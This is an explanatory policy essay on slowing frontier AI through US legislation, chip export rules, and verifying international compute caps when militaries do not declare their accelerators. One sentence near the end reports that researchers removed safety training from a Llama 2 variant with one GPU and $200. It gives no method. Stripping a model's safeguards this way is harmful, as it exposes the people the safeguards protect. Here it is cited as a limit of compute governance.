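Congress could give the government a clear power to slow AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
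| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Direct power over pace | None | None | Limits on growth in capabilities or inputs |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with allocation. Under it, CAISI could make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and compute is the easiest input for officials to measure. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. With such a law, the government could slow a company down without claiming that it was doing so to supply the army.

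Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If chip sales keep doubling every nine months, companies would be buying four times as much compute each quarter when the main rules took effect as when the act passed. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

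The bills are aimed at companies, so they might not cover a model that a government laboratory trained on its own machines. SAFE's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and these tests could cover a private developer's classified work if the evaluators had clearances. A clause specifying whether defence projects count towards a limit on inputs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

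The Commerce Department has already extended its control over who uses chips abroad. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported an interim rule in November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to rent overseas the Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

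The November rule controls chips based on who is using them as well as where they are. Data centre operators will have to know their customers, which should help American officials see where China's developers get their compute. The rule affects the overseas rental market in a similar way to a priority claim, because Chinese customers lose capacity that others can then rent, but it doesn't put any American buyer first.

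### Counting chips when the military won't declare its own

An international limit on AI would need a way to check that each country complied. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, before agreeing on whether to use it. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers human extinction the likely result of present trends. They leave roughly 400 questions open, including how to monitor the compute that governments already know about.

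Undeclared military compute makes that question much harder. Suppose a country has 9 million accelerators in civilian data centres, and inspectors count them to within 1%. The agreement exempts military accelerators, and the country refuses to disclose their number. The table shows how much inspectors would know, depending on how well foreign intelligence agencies can estimate the military's share of the national total.

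| Estimated military share | Military accelerators | National total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.91–9.09 million |
| 5% to 10% | 0.47–1.01 million | 9.38–10.10 million |
| 5% to 20% | 0.47–2.27 million | 9.38–11.36 million |

In the last row, the range for the national total is almost 2 million accelerators wide, eleven times as wide as it would be without the exemption. If the agreement capped each country at 10 million, inspectors couldn't tell whether this country was 600,000 under the cap or more than a million over it.

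Production and import records could narrow the range. If they show that the country has acquired 10 million working accelerators, give or take 5%, subtracting the civilian count leaves 0.41 to 1.59 million. Smuggling makes such records less reliable. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a company that allegedly diverted chips to China. Huang said he was unaware of any diversion.

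Even a narrow range of estimates might not be enough to verify compliance. Suppose the agreement bans training runs of 5×10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's in 2025. If an accelerator sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 145,000 of them could finish such a run in 100 days. The lowest estimate of the military's stock, 470,000 accelerators, would be enough for three of these runs at once, and 1.59 million for about eleven. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the military was doing with its chips as well as how many it had.

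A rival that can't find out how much compute a government holds may overestimate it. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles increased political pressure on the United States to build more of its own. If China believed that the Pentagon had 1.59 million accelerators when it had 470,000, it might build up its own stock to match the higher number.

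### What inspectors could check

The simplest remedy is for countries to declare only how many military chips they have. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would give each advanced chip an identifier and record every sale. A country could register a chip as military without revealing its location or purpose. If the country in the example declared 1 million military accelerators and the registry confirmed that number to within 2%, the range for the national total would shrink to 0.22 million, almost as narrow as with no military chips at all. Secret factories are unlikely to distort the count, because advanced chips are so hard to make.

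Priority claims could help a chip registry if officials recorded each chip that moved to a security agency. Emergency requisitions would be harder to track, because chips might change hands within days and a government at war would be reluctant to update a registry that its enemies could read.

Inspectors could also look for electricity use. The 145,000 accelerators in the example would draw about 145 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But satellites can't easily tell a site full of accelerators from an ordinary data centre, and a country could bury the site or spread the chips across several bases.

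Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by monitoring patterns of activity without reading the data. A cluster that serves users normally has constant internet traffic, while one that is training a model mostly reads files stored nearby. A classified cluster has no link to the public internet, so this test would have to rely on traffic inside the military's own network. Chips could also keep encrypted logs that prove how much training they did and reveal little else. Nuclear inspectors have considered devices that similarly confirm a warhead is real without exposing its design. The versions for AI are still at the research stage.

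A limit on connections between chips may be easier for a military to accept. Sastry and colleagues propose hardware that lets chips communicate freely within a group of fixed size but only slowly outside it. If the agreement limited exempt groups to 20,000 accelerators, the banned training run would take about two years instead of 100 days. The military could still run finished models for intelligence or logistics.

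The Pentagon would probably object, because it wants its planned national centres to train large models. Negotiators could let each country declare a few larger military sites and admit inspectors there under strict rules. A country that refused would at least reveal to the others that it wanted to do large-scale military training.

### Better algorithms weaken every limit

All these calculations assume that a dangerous model will always need the same amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. If the compute required halves every year, then after three years a model that once took 145,000 accelerators 100 days to train would need only about 18,000 for the same time. A military site within the 20,000 limit could train it in about 90 days.

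As algorithms improved, undeclared military chips would become a bigger problem each year even if no one added to them. The parties would have to lower a training limit every year to keep it equally strict, and to do that they would need to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. Some of the best evidence would be inside AI companies and classified programmes, which would have reasons to keep it secret.

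Sastry and colleagues accept that this trend weakens compute governance, but think it leaves some control over the most capable models. Better algorithms also let developers train a stronger model with the same chips, so as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, whoever has the most compute is still likely to be ahead. Governments could then watch a few leading developers and prepare defences before others catch up. This offers little protection if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a new virus, because more groups will reach that level over time.

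Some harmful uses need so little compute that no limit on large clusters would prevent them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, a tiny fraction of what Grok 4 used. Researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Priority claims on accelerators would not affect projects of that size.

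A compute limit or a large priority claim may also slow algorithmic progress. But if a security agency ran its own experiments on the chips it claimed, algorithms would keep improving in secret, and foreign inspectors would rely on an outdated estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs.
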